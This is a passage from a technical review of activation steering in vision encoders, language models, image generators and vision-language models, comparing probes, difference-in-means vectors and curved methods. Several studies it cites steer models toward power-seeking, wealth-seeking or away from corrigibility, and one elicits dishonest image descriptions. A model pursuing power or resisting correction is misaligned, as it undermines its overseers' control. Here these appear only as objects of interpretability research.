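The features affect predictions in all three models, but least in DINO. DINO may spread information about a class over more features, or the transcoder may have captured that information less well.

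Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, showed the effects of steering as images. They changed features of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 just before the last layer, using the same formula as Stevens and colleagues. For each feature, they edited only the patches that held most of that feature's activity, then used a separate decoder to turn the patch tokens back into a picture. One feature could have represented a bird's pose or its pale tail, and strengthening it turned the tail feathers white.

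To check the result, they fed the new picture back into the encoder and measured the feature again. Single patch features moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, where chance would presumably give about 50%. Class token features did so in 87.0% of cases. Errors in the autoencoder and decoder also lower these figures, so they don't measure the encoder alone.

The decoder can't read the class token, so Gu and colleagues steer through the patches instead. For each picture, they calculate how sensitive the class-token feature is to every patch feature, then add a weighted combination of the most influential ones. Because the combination differs between pictures and even between patches, the result shows that a few dozen sparse directions are enough to control the feature locally, but not that one vector would work everywhere. The sparse combination was still more reliable than the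 raw gradient, which ruined the picture once the change exceeded about 1% of the total length of the patch activations.

### Training an encoder to follow prompts

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, use the word "steerable" for something different. Their system, SteerViT, keeps DINOv2 frozen and inserts new attention layers into every other block. Through these layers, each patch token can take in information from a text prompt, such as "fruit bowl". The update to the patch tokens Z is

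Z′ = Z + tanh(a) × Attention(Z, prompt)

The learned number a starts at zero, so the system begins as an exact copy of DINOv2. The additions have 21 million trainable parameters. They train on 2.28 million image-description pairs to mark the patches that a description refers to.

The main test uses pictures of six kinds of scene, to which an image editor added small objects. For example, given a picture of a kitchen with a fruit bowl, the system has to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl among 495 pictures of kitchens. DINOv2 succeeded in 43.7% of searches and SteerViT, which also takes a text prompt, in 96.0%, compared with 20% for guessing. SteerViT's accuracy fell by 48.3 percentage points when the prompt named the wrong object, so it was following the text. On unedited photographs, SteerViT succeeded in 25.4% of searches with a text prompt, compared with 9.6% for DINOv2.

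SteerViT adds vectors to the residual stream, as representation engineering does, but it computes a new one for every patch, picture and prompt, so it could work even if DINOv2's activations had no common direction for "fruit bowl". Its results do show that DINOv2's frozen layers can carry information about a small object through to the class token when the patch tokens change in the right way. Adding a fixed fruit-bowl vector to the same model would be a useful baseline, because the difference in performance would show how much of the improvement depends on tailoring the change to each picture.

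## Whether linear readability predicts successful steering

If steering works because of linear structure, a vector that reads a concept well should also steer it well, and concepts that are easy to read should respond best to steering. Testing this requires measuring reading and steering on the same concepts. Nearly all the researchers who have done so studied language models, whose written answers make it easy to score whether steering worked.

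### Detection and steering scores compared

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma language models. They computed the probe, the difference in means and several other vectors from 144 texts per concept, and took features from existing autoencoders. They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For steering, they applied each method while the model followed instructions unrelated to the concept. A second language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

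| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best finetuning method | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

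The linear probe and the difference in means detect concepts equally well, but the probe steers less than half as well. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detects a concept greatly improves detection but doesn't improve steering. Every method was tested on the same concepts, so these gaps come from the vectors. The averages don't show whether concepts that are easier to detect are also easier to steer.

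Image encoders take no instructions, so the ranking against prompting doesn't apply to them. The gap between the probe and the difference in means might still appear in image encoders, because its likely cause doesn't depend on language.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

A probe relies on whatever separates two groups most cleanly. Suppose the activations for texts with a concept differ from those for texts without it by (1, 1) on average, and that within each group the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The best linear detector then has weights proportional to (1, 9), because the second number is less noisy. Steering along (1, 9) changes the second number nine times as much as the first, although the two groups differ equally in both on average.

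Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of vectors between these two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

In this formula, v is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. In the example, λ = 0 gives the detector's direction, λ = 7 gives (1, 2), and a very large λ gives (1, 1). Stronger steering disturbs a model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all the vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

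In tests of truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, the best vector for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best vector for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate vector steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing matched those used for steering.

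Probes also pick up directions that later layers barely respond to. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to the directions with the largest downstream effect. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially and often worked as well as steering with the difference in means.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the cosine similarity between the directions for detecting and controlling a behaviour was only 0.12–0.20 in four language models, and it didn't predict how steerable the behaviour was. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports better predictions from how well a concept aligns with the model's output layer. This alignment measures the model's use of the concept more directly than a trained probe does.

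### Vectors that steer backwards

Some vectors detect a concept very well but suppress it when added to a model's activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They studied five concepts: refusal, truthfulness, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards) and corrigibility (accepting correction).

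For each concept, they computed the difference in means at the output of every attention head and kept the heads that detected the concept well, usually with an AUROC of at least 0.85. They then steered one head at a time at more than 40 positive and negative strengths, discarding those that broke the model's answers. A vector is inverted if the concept becomes steadily weaker as the strength rises. In Qwen, one vector for wealth-seeking had an AUROC of 0.97, yet every increase in strength made the model less likely to choose wealth-seeking answers.

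The team found three inverted vectors for each of the 15 model-concept pairs, but they had searched for the strongest examples. A full count in Gemma better shows how common inversion is. The table counts vectors across all five concepts that have a nearly steady effect of at least the stated size.

| Where the vector was added | Vectors tested | Inverted, effect ≥ 0.1 | Normal, effect ≥ 0.1 | Inverted, effect ≥ 0.3 | Normal, effect ≥ 0.3 |
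|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 529 | 85 | 95 | 42 | 52 |
| Output of a whole layer | 91 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 9 |

Inverted vectors are almost as common as normal ones in single heads, but they are rarer and weaker in the output of a whole layer, where most steering takes place.

The proposed explanation is that some later heads also detect the concept, and that adding a normal vector makes their activations look as if the concept were present, while adding an inverted vector makes them look as if it were absent. The average response of these heads, measured before the model generates any text, correctly classified 82% of the vectors as normal or inverted. Reversing the sign of each vector that produced a negative average response improved an existing steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

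This identifies inverted vectors but does not explain why the later heads respond that way, and Torop and colleagues call it a diagnostic rather than a cause. One possible explanation is that a head detects a concept so that later layers can counteract it, much as a thermostat regulates heat. The thermostat's reading rises with the room's temperature, but warming its sensor by hand turns the heating off and cools the room. This mechanism would not be specific to text, so the sign is worth checking before steering single heads in a vision transformer.

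An earlier paper from the same group gives more support for a link between linear readability and successful steering. In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) steered the queries and values inside attention heads instead of the heads' outputs. Concepts were linearly separable in a larger share of the queries and values than of the outputs, and steering there gave the best results in 13 of 16 experiments. But changing a query also changes which words a head attends to, so better separability may not be the reason for the gain.

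### Which concepts respond

In 2024, Tan and colleagues showed that the reliability of steering varies greatly between concepts and between inputs. Braun (2026) recounts in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that some behaviours couldn't be steered at all, and that vectors often failed when the prompt changed. Torop and colleagues report that, for some combinations of model, dataset and layer, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 3% to 50% of inputs.

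Braun used the activations of Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality to study why steering is more reliable in some cases than others. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed the same way, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. The directional agreement between pairs is almost the same quantity as the direction-consistency score that Sonthalia and colleagues measured within groups of images.

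Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models and 38 datasets. Like Tan and colleagues, they defined steerability as a slope: how fast the model's preference for the target answer over its opposite grows with steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the concept + total variance without it)

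Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. It was still 0.74 after controlling for layer, so the correlation doesn't merely reflect that some layers are better for steering.

Part of this correlation may be an artefact of vector length. Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't standardise the length of their vectors, so a longer v gives a bigger push at the same nominal strength, which usually makes the slope steeper, and it also raises the SNR. On the personality datasets, the correlation between ‖v‖² alone and steerability was 0.60–0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models but close to zero in the two Llama models. The average cosine between v and the individual differences is a fairer predictor because it doesn't depend on the length of v. Its correlation with steerability was 0.68 after controlling for layer, so steerability does appear to be linked to having a consistent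 direction, which is a stronger property than being readable by a probe.

A readable direction may also need a minimum probe score before it affects behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed a direction associated with giving in to the user from three language models. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although the lower score was statistically significant. Removing a direction that scored 0.778 lowered the model's rate of changing its answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to locate a threshold, especially since each comes from a different model.

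Evidence from outside text is mixed. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares layers in speech recognition models. In Whisper, a layer's probe accuracy for the speaker's gender was uncorrelated with the benefit of steering at that layer (correlation 0.004), and the best layer for probing was 14 layers away from the best layer for steering. In HuBERT, the correlation for the speaker's age was 0.64, and the best layers were adjacent.

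### Directions after further training

A steering vector found in one version of a model may not fit a later version. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The direction separating reasoning questions from factual ones had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 between the two versions, and 0.17 in the layer where it changed most. A new probe still separated the questions perfectly in both versions.

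Nabi didn't test steering. If the updated direction is the right one, its cosine of 0.45 with the old vector means that the old vector, even at its best strength, brings an activation only about 11% closer to its target. The study used only 400 questions. A classifier based on word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.99, so the direction may reflect vocabulary more than reasoning.

Sadeghi and Becker saw a similar pattern when they moved vectors between different language models, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 model pairs, although most of these differences were too uncertain to classify. Both results suggest recomputing a steering vector after finetuning a vision encoder, even if the old concept is still easy to read.

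### Curved paths or better steps

If steering often fails because concepts follow curves, a method that moves along curves should do better. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method. It maps activations into a space whose coordinates are polynomial functions of the original ones, takes a fixed step there in the direction from one group's average to the other's, and maps the result back. In the original space, the direction and length of the step depend on the starting point, whereas ordinary steering, the paper's baseline, adds the same vector to every activation.

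The table shows their results for a small Llama model. The top four rows give the percentage-point rise in the probability of the target answer, and the others give the rise in a judge's score out of 100. The last column gives the correlation between the length of Curveball's step and the distance an activation had to travel.

| Concept | Straight | Curveball | Step length and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
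| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 0.43 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 0.38 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | −0.42 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 0.09 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 0.06 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 0.00 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 0.14 |

Curveball won clearly on three concepts, the only ones for which it took longer steps when an input had further to move. On the other concepts it won only slightly or lost. One would expect this pattern if much of the benefit came from adjusting the step length to each input, which a straight method could also do.

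Step length probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball raised corrigible answers by 93.4 points, while straight steering at its best strength raised them by only 2.1, so the straight vector was probably poor. Raval and colleagues also divided the activations for corrigibility into clusters and found that each cluster's best direction was far from the overall best direction. But several straight directions, one for each cluster, would produce the same pattern without any curve, just as dirt can have one direction in kitchens and another in carpets.

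The other evidence for curvature has similar gaps. In a simulation, Curveball's advantage grew as the data lay on more sharply curved spheres. These spheres were also smaller, but the range of steering strengths stayed the same, so the same push was 200 times larger relative to the data on the most curved sphere than on the least curved one. That push would also overshoot on a small flat dataset. Another test measured the ratio of the shortest path through the data to the straight-line distance in an autoencoder's compressed space, but a decoder that doubles every distance would give a ratio of 2 even for flat data.

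Separating the explanations would take two more baselines, one using a single straight direction with a step fitted to each input and the other using one straight direction per cluster. *RAPTOR* (2026) fits the step to each input along a straight direction. The strengths it needed were typically about 4 to 12 but went as high as 249, so a fixed step is clearly crude. However, RAPTOR counts steering as successful when its own probe detects the concept, which a large enough step along the probe's weights always achieves. Curveball's results therefore show that one fixed vector is often inadequate, but they don't show that the concepts are curved.

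### The missing test in vision

No published study appears to correlate a measure of linearity with steering success across visual concepts. The closest, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026), reads and steers the same attributes in models that pass an image encoder's patch vectors to a language model. It derives directions from the language model's response to small changes in those vectors. With 16 images, these directions identified colours more accurately than a trained probe (72.5% against 55.0%) but object names less accurately (78.7% against 86.8%). These directions also steered better than earlier methods that used 256 times as many images. Like AxBench, the study compares methods rather than concepts. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) steers with probe weights and shows examples of changed descriptions,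 but does not report a success rate for each concept.

Results from language models can't settle whether linear readability predicts successful steering in vision transformers. The language-model studies use pairs of test questions that differ only in the answer. Photographs rarely come in such pairs, so a difference in means computed from images contains more irrelevant information. Steering a language model also adds the vector again at every word the model generates, while an image encoder runs once.

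Existing data would make the experiment fairly cheap. Sonthalia and colleagues' ten concepts already come sorted into regimes, and they vary widely in how well their directions carry over. Researchers would have to measure this again at the layer they steer, because the existing scores describe only the final output. With a 12-layer CLIP model, the steps could be:

1. At layer 6, compute the average change from clean to dirty in each regime, and the cosine between the averages for kitchens and carpets.
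2. Add the kitchen vector to new pictures of clean carpets at several strengths, and measure how fast their similarity to "a dirty carpet" rises relative to "a clean carpet".
3. Do the same with the carpets' own vector and with random vectors, comparing all of them at strengths that disturb unrelated captions equally.
4. Divide the kitchen vector's effect by that of the carpets' own vector, so that concepts with more responsive captions don't look more linear.
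5. Repeat for every concept and pair of regimes, and correlate this ratio with the cosine.

Steering one layer at a time would keep the results interpretable. When Chatzoudis and colleagues steered the last two layers of CLIP ViT-B/16 instead of only the last, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.08% to 65.72%. When they steered the last three, it fell to 59.36%, which is worse than no steering.

Ten concepts would be too few to establish whether linear readability predicts successful steering, because a rank correlation between the two would have to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. Adding regimes helps less than adding concepts, since results for the same concept under different regimes aren't independent.

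If later layers respond only to the part of the kitchen vector along the carpets' own direction, the ratio should equal the cosine, so a cosine of 0.4 would give 40% of the effect. A much higher ratio would suggest that later layers process the two directions as one concept, so low consistency at layer 6 would matter less for steering. If even the carpets' own vector did no better than a random one, the concept would be readable at that layer but not steerable there with a difference-in-means vector.

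## Steering image-generating models

Image generators make the effects of steering easier to judge than image encoders do, because a working vector visibly changes the picture. Diffusion and flow models make an image by removing noise in repeated steps. In training, a flow model sees mixtures of a picture x₀ and random noise ε,

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

where t is the share of noise. It learns to predict the velocity ε − x₀, the rate at which the mixture changes as t rises. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise (t = 1), predicts the velocity, moves a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats until t = 0. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands.

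Unlike an encoder, a generator runs once per denoising step, and its activations change as the noise is removed, so a steering vector found at one step may not work at another. Many recent generators are transformers that process text tokens from the prompt together with patch tokens from the noisy image. Because each token can attend to both kinds, text and patch tokens may both represent a concept such as dirt, and an experimenter has to choose which to steer.

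### Earlier methods

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, steered the U-Net, the convolutional network in early diffusion models. A U-Net shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Kwon and colleagues added vectors at the coarsest point, which they called h-space. They reported that h-space is linear, that the same vector has a similar effect on different images, and that its effect is consistent across denoising steps. Each collection they tested contained one kind of image, such as faces, dogs or churches, which makes a shared direction easier to find than it would be across varied subjects.

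Their procedure uses each noise prediction twice, once to estimate the finished picture and once to set up the next step, and steers only the estimate. This requires two runs of the network per step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) obtained very similar edits with one run per step by changing the vector's length. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) computed directions separately for each image and found that they overlapped enough to be averaged into directions shared across images.

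Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, applied one method to both language models and image generators. Activation transport changes each number a in an activation separately:

T(a) = ωa + β

To find ω and β, the method records the number on inputs with and without the concept, sorts each list, and fits a straight line that maps the values without the concept to the values with it. Suppose the values are 1, 2 and 3 without the concept and 5, 5.5 and 6 with it. Adding the difference in means, 3.5, gives 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, which extends past the real range at both ends. The fitted map, 0.5a + 4.5, gives 5, 5.5 and 6. A strength between 0 and 1 moves each number part of the way toward its mapped value.

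In the U-Net of Stable Diffusion XL, steering at full strength towards styles such as cyberpunk and watercolour raised the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised the style from about 12% to 95%. The pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. The method also worked on FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer. The change T(a) − a depends on a whenever ω differs from 1, so the method's success doesn't require additive linearity. This extra flexibility doesn't always help: in language models, the plain difference in means reduced toxic output about as much as the fitted map did (7.7-fold against 7.5-fold in Gemma 2 2B).

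### Removing concepts with SHIFT

Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, use steering mainly to stop FLUX.1 from drawing unwanted things. They work with two versions, FLUX.1-dev, which they run for 28 steps, and FLUX.1-schnell, which needs only four. The method has four stages:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". They use 135 pairs for nudity and 20 for the cartoon dog Snoopy.
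2. Compute a vector for the text encoder. FLUX.1 receives a CLIP vector that summarises the whole prompt and influences every block of the transformer. The difference between the summaries gives the steering vector.
3. Compute vectors for the transformer. Run both prompts from the same noise, record the text tokens after each of the 19 blocks that keep text and image tokens separate, and average the differences. Each block and each text position gets its own vector, scaled to length 1.
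4. During generation, subtract the vectors to remove the concept or add them to insert it, then restore each token's original length.

The general form of the method uses a separate set of transformer vectors for each denoising step, while the default version computes one set at the first step and reuses it throughout.

The strength in the transformer depends on the prompt:

α = γ × c × p / (1 − p)

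Here γ is a constant, and c is the cosine similarity between CLIP's text vectors for the prompt and the concept, limited to between 0 and 0.15. A linear classifier estimates p, the probability that the concept is present, from the block's text tokens. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the last factor nine times larger. An unrelated prompt usually gets little or no steering.

The main test uses 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and a detector that counts exposed body parts. The other methods in the table change the model's weights.

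| Method | Detections, FLUX.1-schnell | Detections, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 612 | 605 |
| SHIFT | 105 | 152 |
| SHIFT with vectors from schnell | – | 156 |
| Concept Ablation | 342 | 344 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 364 | 173 |
| EraseAnything | 408 | 199 |

SHIFT's lead is large on schnell but small on dev. Several competing methods were designed for older models and have no recommended settings for FLUX.1, which may put them at a disadvantage. SHIFT barely changed how well schnell's pictures matched ordinary captions.

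The vectors reduce nudity even when the prompt does not explicitly mention it. Only 72 of the test prompts refer to nudity explicitly, and on the other 4,631, SHIFT reduced detections in dev from 544 to 146. SHIFT is less precise with small objects. When it was used to remove glasses, 52% of pictures still showed them at the highest strength tested, down from 93%, and the rest of the picture changed considerably.

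Some of the directions are also less specific than their names. The directions for six kinds of inappropriate content have an average cosine similarity of 0.89, so subtracting all of them moves the text tokens along nearly one axis. Steering against seven categories at once lowered the share of inappropriate pictures from 40.6% to 14.0%, while the share with EraseAnything was 33.7%.

Konovalova and colleagues also compared kinds of vector in a variant that steers the output of attention, measuring how closely the pictures still matched "Snoopy". Separate vectors for each text position lowered the score from 28.3 to 15.9. A single difference-in-means vector, averaged over all positions, lowered it to 22.8, and the weights of a linear probe lowered it to 23.9. The probe was only slightly worse than the averaged vector, a much smaller gap than in AxBench's language models.

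### Reinforcement learning and constant vectors

Reinforcement learning improves an image generator by rewarding pictures that score well, for example because a sign shows the requested words. This training usually changes millions of weights. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the improvement a few constant vectors can reproduce in the original model.

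In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they add one vector to each block output. All image tokens at that output receive the same vector, as do all text tokens at theirs, whatever the prompt or the starting noise. The vectors differ only between the early and late halves of the denoising steps and between two passes that the model makes at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The model combines the two passes as

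v = v_empty + 4.5 (v_prompt − v_empty)

A change in the prompt pass therefore counts 4.5 times, and one in the empty pass −3.5 times. With 47 block outputs of 1,536 numbers each, the total is

47 × 1,536 × 2 × 2 = 288,768 parameters

The reinforcement-learning update that these vectors imitate has 18.8 million.

Meral and colleagues found the vectors in two ways. The first was to average the difference between the trained model's activations and the original's. The second was to fit the vectors by gradient descent, so that the steered model predicts the same velocities as the trained one:

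minimise the average of ‖v_steered − v_trained‖²

Neither method uses the reward. The table shows how much of the trained model's gain in reward each recovers.

| Model | What the reward measures | Average difference | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference, no penalty for drifting from the original | 70.8% | 95.2% |
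| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct text in the picture | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct objects, colours and positions | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Visual reasoning tasks | 60.8% | 89.8% |

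The original model wrote the requested text exactly right in 21.4% of pictures, the trained model in 62.9% and the steered model in 60.2%. Random vectors of the same lengths made pictures much worse, so the vectors' directions matter. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning on the vectors alone, starting from zero, achieved 104.6% of the trained models' gain on text and 103.6% of their gain on preference.

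The average difference recovered much less. For preference, it pointed in nearly the right direction but was too short. For text, the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the average difference kept 96% of the gain, so the largest average change in the activations had little to do with better spelling. Any method that steers with a difference in means could have the same problem.

### How one vector helps different prompts

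The frozen network turns the constant vector into a different change for each prompt. Suppose a patch token gives 20% of its attention to text tokens and 80% to image tokens, a ratio of 0.25. Adding the same vector δ to the key of every text token multiplies this ratio by

exp(q · δ / √d)

where q is the patch's query and d is the number of entries in it. If the factor is 2, the ratio becomes 0.5 and text gets 33% of the attention. For a patch whose query gives a factor of one half, text gets only 11%. What each patch then reads still depends on the words in the prompt.

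Meral and colleagues tested whether steering affects the image mainly through the text tokens. They steered the model but had its image tokens attend to text tokens from the unsteered model, which left only 20.5% of the gain on text and 10.5% of the gain on preference. In models trained with reinforcement learning, the same replacement left 26.4% and 24.5% of the gains, so this training also acts mostly through the text tokens.

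### Where the constant vectors fall short

Constant vectors do worse when training adds something that the original model can't draw. Meral and colleagues used supervised training on pictures to teach FLUX.1-dev the faces of six fictional people, then fitted constant vectors to the result. The vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in facial similarity, while an input-dependent update with the same number of parameters recovered 81–91%. After reinforcement learning, input-dependent updates had no detectable advantage over constant vectors. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a generator toward things it can already do.

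The vectors also reproduce unwanted effects of training. Both the trained model and the steered model that imitates it lost nearly half of the original model's colour variation and about half of its variety among pictures for the same prompt.

The word "is" in the paper's title is too strong. Constant vectors are enough to produce most of the gain, but Meral and colleagues don't claim that the trained models depend on them. The fitted vectors closed 88% of the squared gap in velocity between the original model and the one trained for preference, but only 69% for the one trained on text. Some of this success is not specific to the training, since vectors fitted to random weight changes of similar size reduced the error by 33–44%.

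The study also does not identify a direction for legible text. Two sets of vectors fitted from different starting points gave nearly equal gains on text, but their cosine similarity was only 0.33. The result is strong evidence that constant vectors can control a generator, but weak evidence about how it represents any one concept, because all 188 vectors act together and the network responds to them nonlinearly.

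### Text tokens and visual representations

SHIFT steers only the text summary and the text tokens, so it may depend on linear structure from the text encoders. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) likewise attributes the prompt's representation to the text encoder rather than the diffusion model.

A straight path through the text input can produce a curved path in a visual representation. *ELROND* (2026) moved the text input of Stable Diffusion XL in equal steps from "Person" to "Old person". The person in the images aged smoothly, but the images' CLIP vectors followed a strongly curved path, and 700 transitions between other concepts were also far from straight. But CLIP is a separate network, so this doesn't show that the generator's own image tokens follow a curve.

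Text tokens inside a diffusion transformer also receive information from image tokens. But when Meral and colleagues removed the effect of training or steering on that information, at least 84% of the gains remained. Text-side steering in that model therefore works mostly like a better prompt. It shows that the generator responds to a linear change in its instructions, but this is only indirect evidence about visual concepts.

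Steering image tokens is more direct. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors for the image tokens alone and recovered 91.4% of the gain in the text reward and 84.9% of the gain in the preference reward. Constant vectors can therefore control image tokens, although neither reward corresponds to a single visual concept.

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś et al., 2026) tested single concepts in the image tokens of FLUX.1. It generated pictures from the same noise with five ordered descriptions, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and compared what one block added to the patch tokens for each. If curliness were a direction, the additions for the three middle descriptions would lie on the line between those for straight and coily hair.

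The changes didn't follow a straight line for any concept tested. The part of the change perpendicular to the line was typically more than 0.7 times as long as the change itself. By Pythagoras, the part along the line was then at most about 0.7 times as long, though the line still captures some of the change. Different wording may explain some of the bend, since "coily" may change more about the person than how tight the curls are.

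Butt and colleagues also fitted a curve through all five descriptions and steered along it. Steering along a straight line often left the image almost unchanged and then jumped to the final state, while steering along the curve produced wavy hair before curly hair. The changes predicted by the curve had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with the actual changes, compared with 0.37 for a straight line. But the curve still left 47% of the variance in the changes unexplained, compared with 62% for the line. Even for curliness, a straight line captured 75% of the variation along the learned curve. Some of the curve's benefit may come from fitting the size of each step to the input, as with Curveball in language models.

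### Vectors that depend on the denoising step

A steering vector that changes with the denoising step can still be the same for every image at a given step. It then supports a claim about a fixed direction at one layer and one step, much as using a separate vector for each layer supports a claim about a fixed direction at one layer. SHIFT uses a separate vector for each text position, which weakens the claim more because the same position holds different words in different prompts.

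Using one vector for all steps works almost as well as using different vectors at different steps. SHIFT removed Snoopy from images equally well with a single set of vectors and with a new set for each step. Meral and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's human preference score by 1.46 points with one set for all steps and by 1.47 with separate sets for early and late steps.

A concept's direction can change between steps. SHIFT's directions drift away from the first-step direction and are least similar to it in the third or fourth of schnell's four steps. Steering only the first two steps removed Snoopy as effectively as steering all four, while steering only the last two had no more effect than the text-encoder vector alone. Text tokens have little influence in those later steps, so an outdated vector does no visible harm. Similarly, the average change from preference training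 had a cosine similarity of 0.09 between the first five and last five of 40 steps, but most of the reward gain came from the early steps.

*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that the styles of different artists remain in separate clusters in h-space at several noise levels. The direction from one cluster to another could still rotate between noise levels. A harder test would be to compute a vector for a detail that forms late, such as the texture of fur, in the first steps and use it to steer the patch tokens in the last steps.

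## Steering models that combine language with images or sound

Vision-language models generate text answers to questions about pictures. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. An image encoder, often the vision transformer from CLIP or SigLIP, turns the picture into patch vectors. A small network, the connector, converts these into image tokens, which are vectors that a language model can use. The language model processes the image tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence and generates the answer one token at a time.

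Some models connect the image encoder and the language model differently. Qwen3-VL also feeds image features into several early layers of the language model. Llama 3.2 Vision uses extra attention layers to pass information from the patch vectors to the text tokens. Audio-language models have the same overall design, with a sound encoder in place of the image encoder.

This design makes steering results hard to interpret. Experimenters usually add their vectors inside the language model, so success may show only that steering works on language models. A vector that makes a language model write cheerfully will probably do so whether or not the text is about a photograph. The vector may also carry little information about the picture, because researchers often run the same picture under two different instructions and subtract the activations, which cancels most of what the picture contributed.

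Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, take a more favourable view, citing four studies of vision-language models as a sign that steering generalises beyond text. In their view, steering needs only enough approximate linear structure for additive changes to have predictable effects, even if the linear representation hypothesis doesn't hold everywhere. But one of the four studies, *SteerVLM* by Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), changes activations only in the language model, after the connector has converted the image, so it can't show that visual representations are steerable.

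### Reading honesty in Idefics2

Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe *Why Representation Engineering Works* as the first attempt to extend representation engineering to vision-language models. However, Parekh and colleagues cite work from 2024 on steering such models, including one project that used fixed vectors in both the image encoder and the language model to reduce mentions of objects not in the image.

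Tian and colleagues find an honesty direction in Idefics2-8B using the reading method of Zou and colleagues. They apply it to descriptions of a photograph that the model writes while pretending to be an honest or a dishonest person. Both prompts come with the same picture, so the direction mainly reflects the instruction. In a dishonest description of the Golden Gate Bridge, the honesty score drops at words that exaggerate the bridge's length or name the wrong material. Tian and colleagues show similar examples for fairness, power and fearlessness, but they report no accuracy on a test set and never add a vector to the model.

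Their theory concerns the attention step O = AV. Row i of A holds the attention weights of token i, and the rows of V are the value vectors. The weights in each row add up to 1, so the largest eigenvalue of A is 1, and its eigenvector u₁ has the same entry for every token. They then write

A = u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + λ₃u₃u₃ᵀ + …

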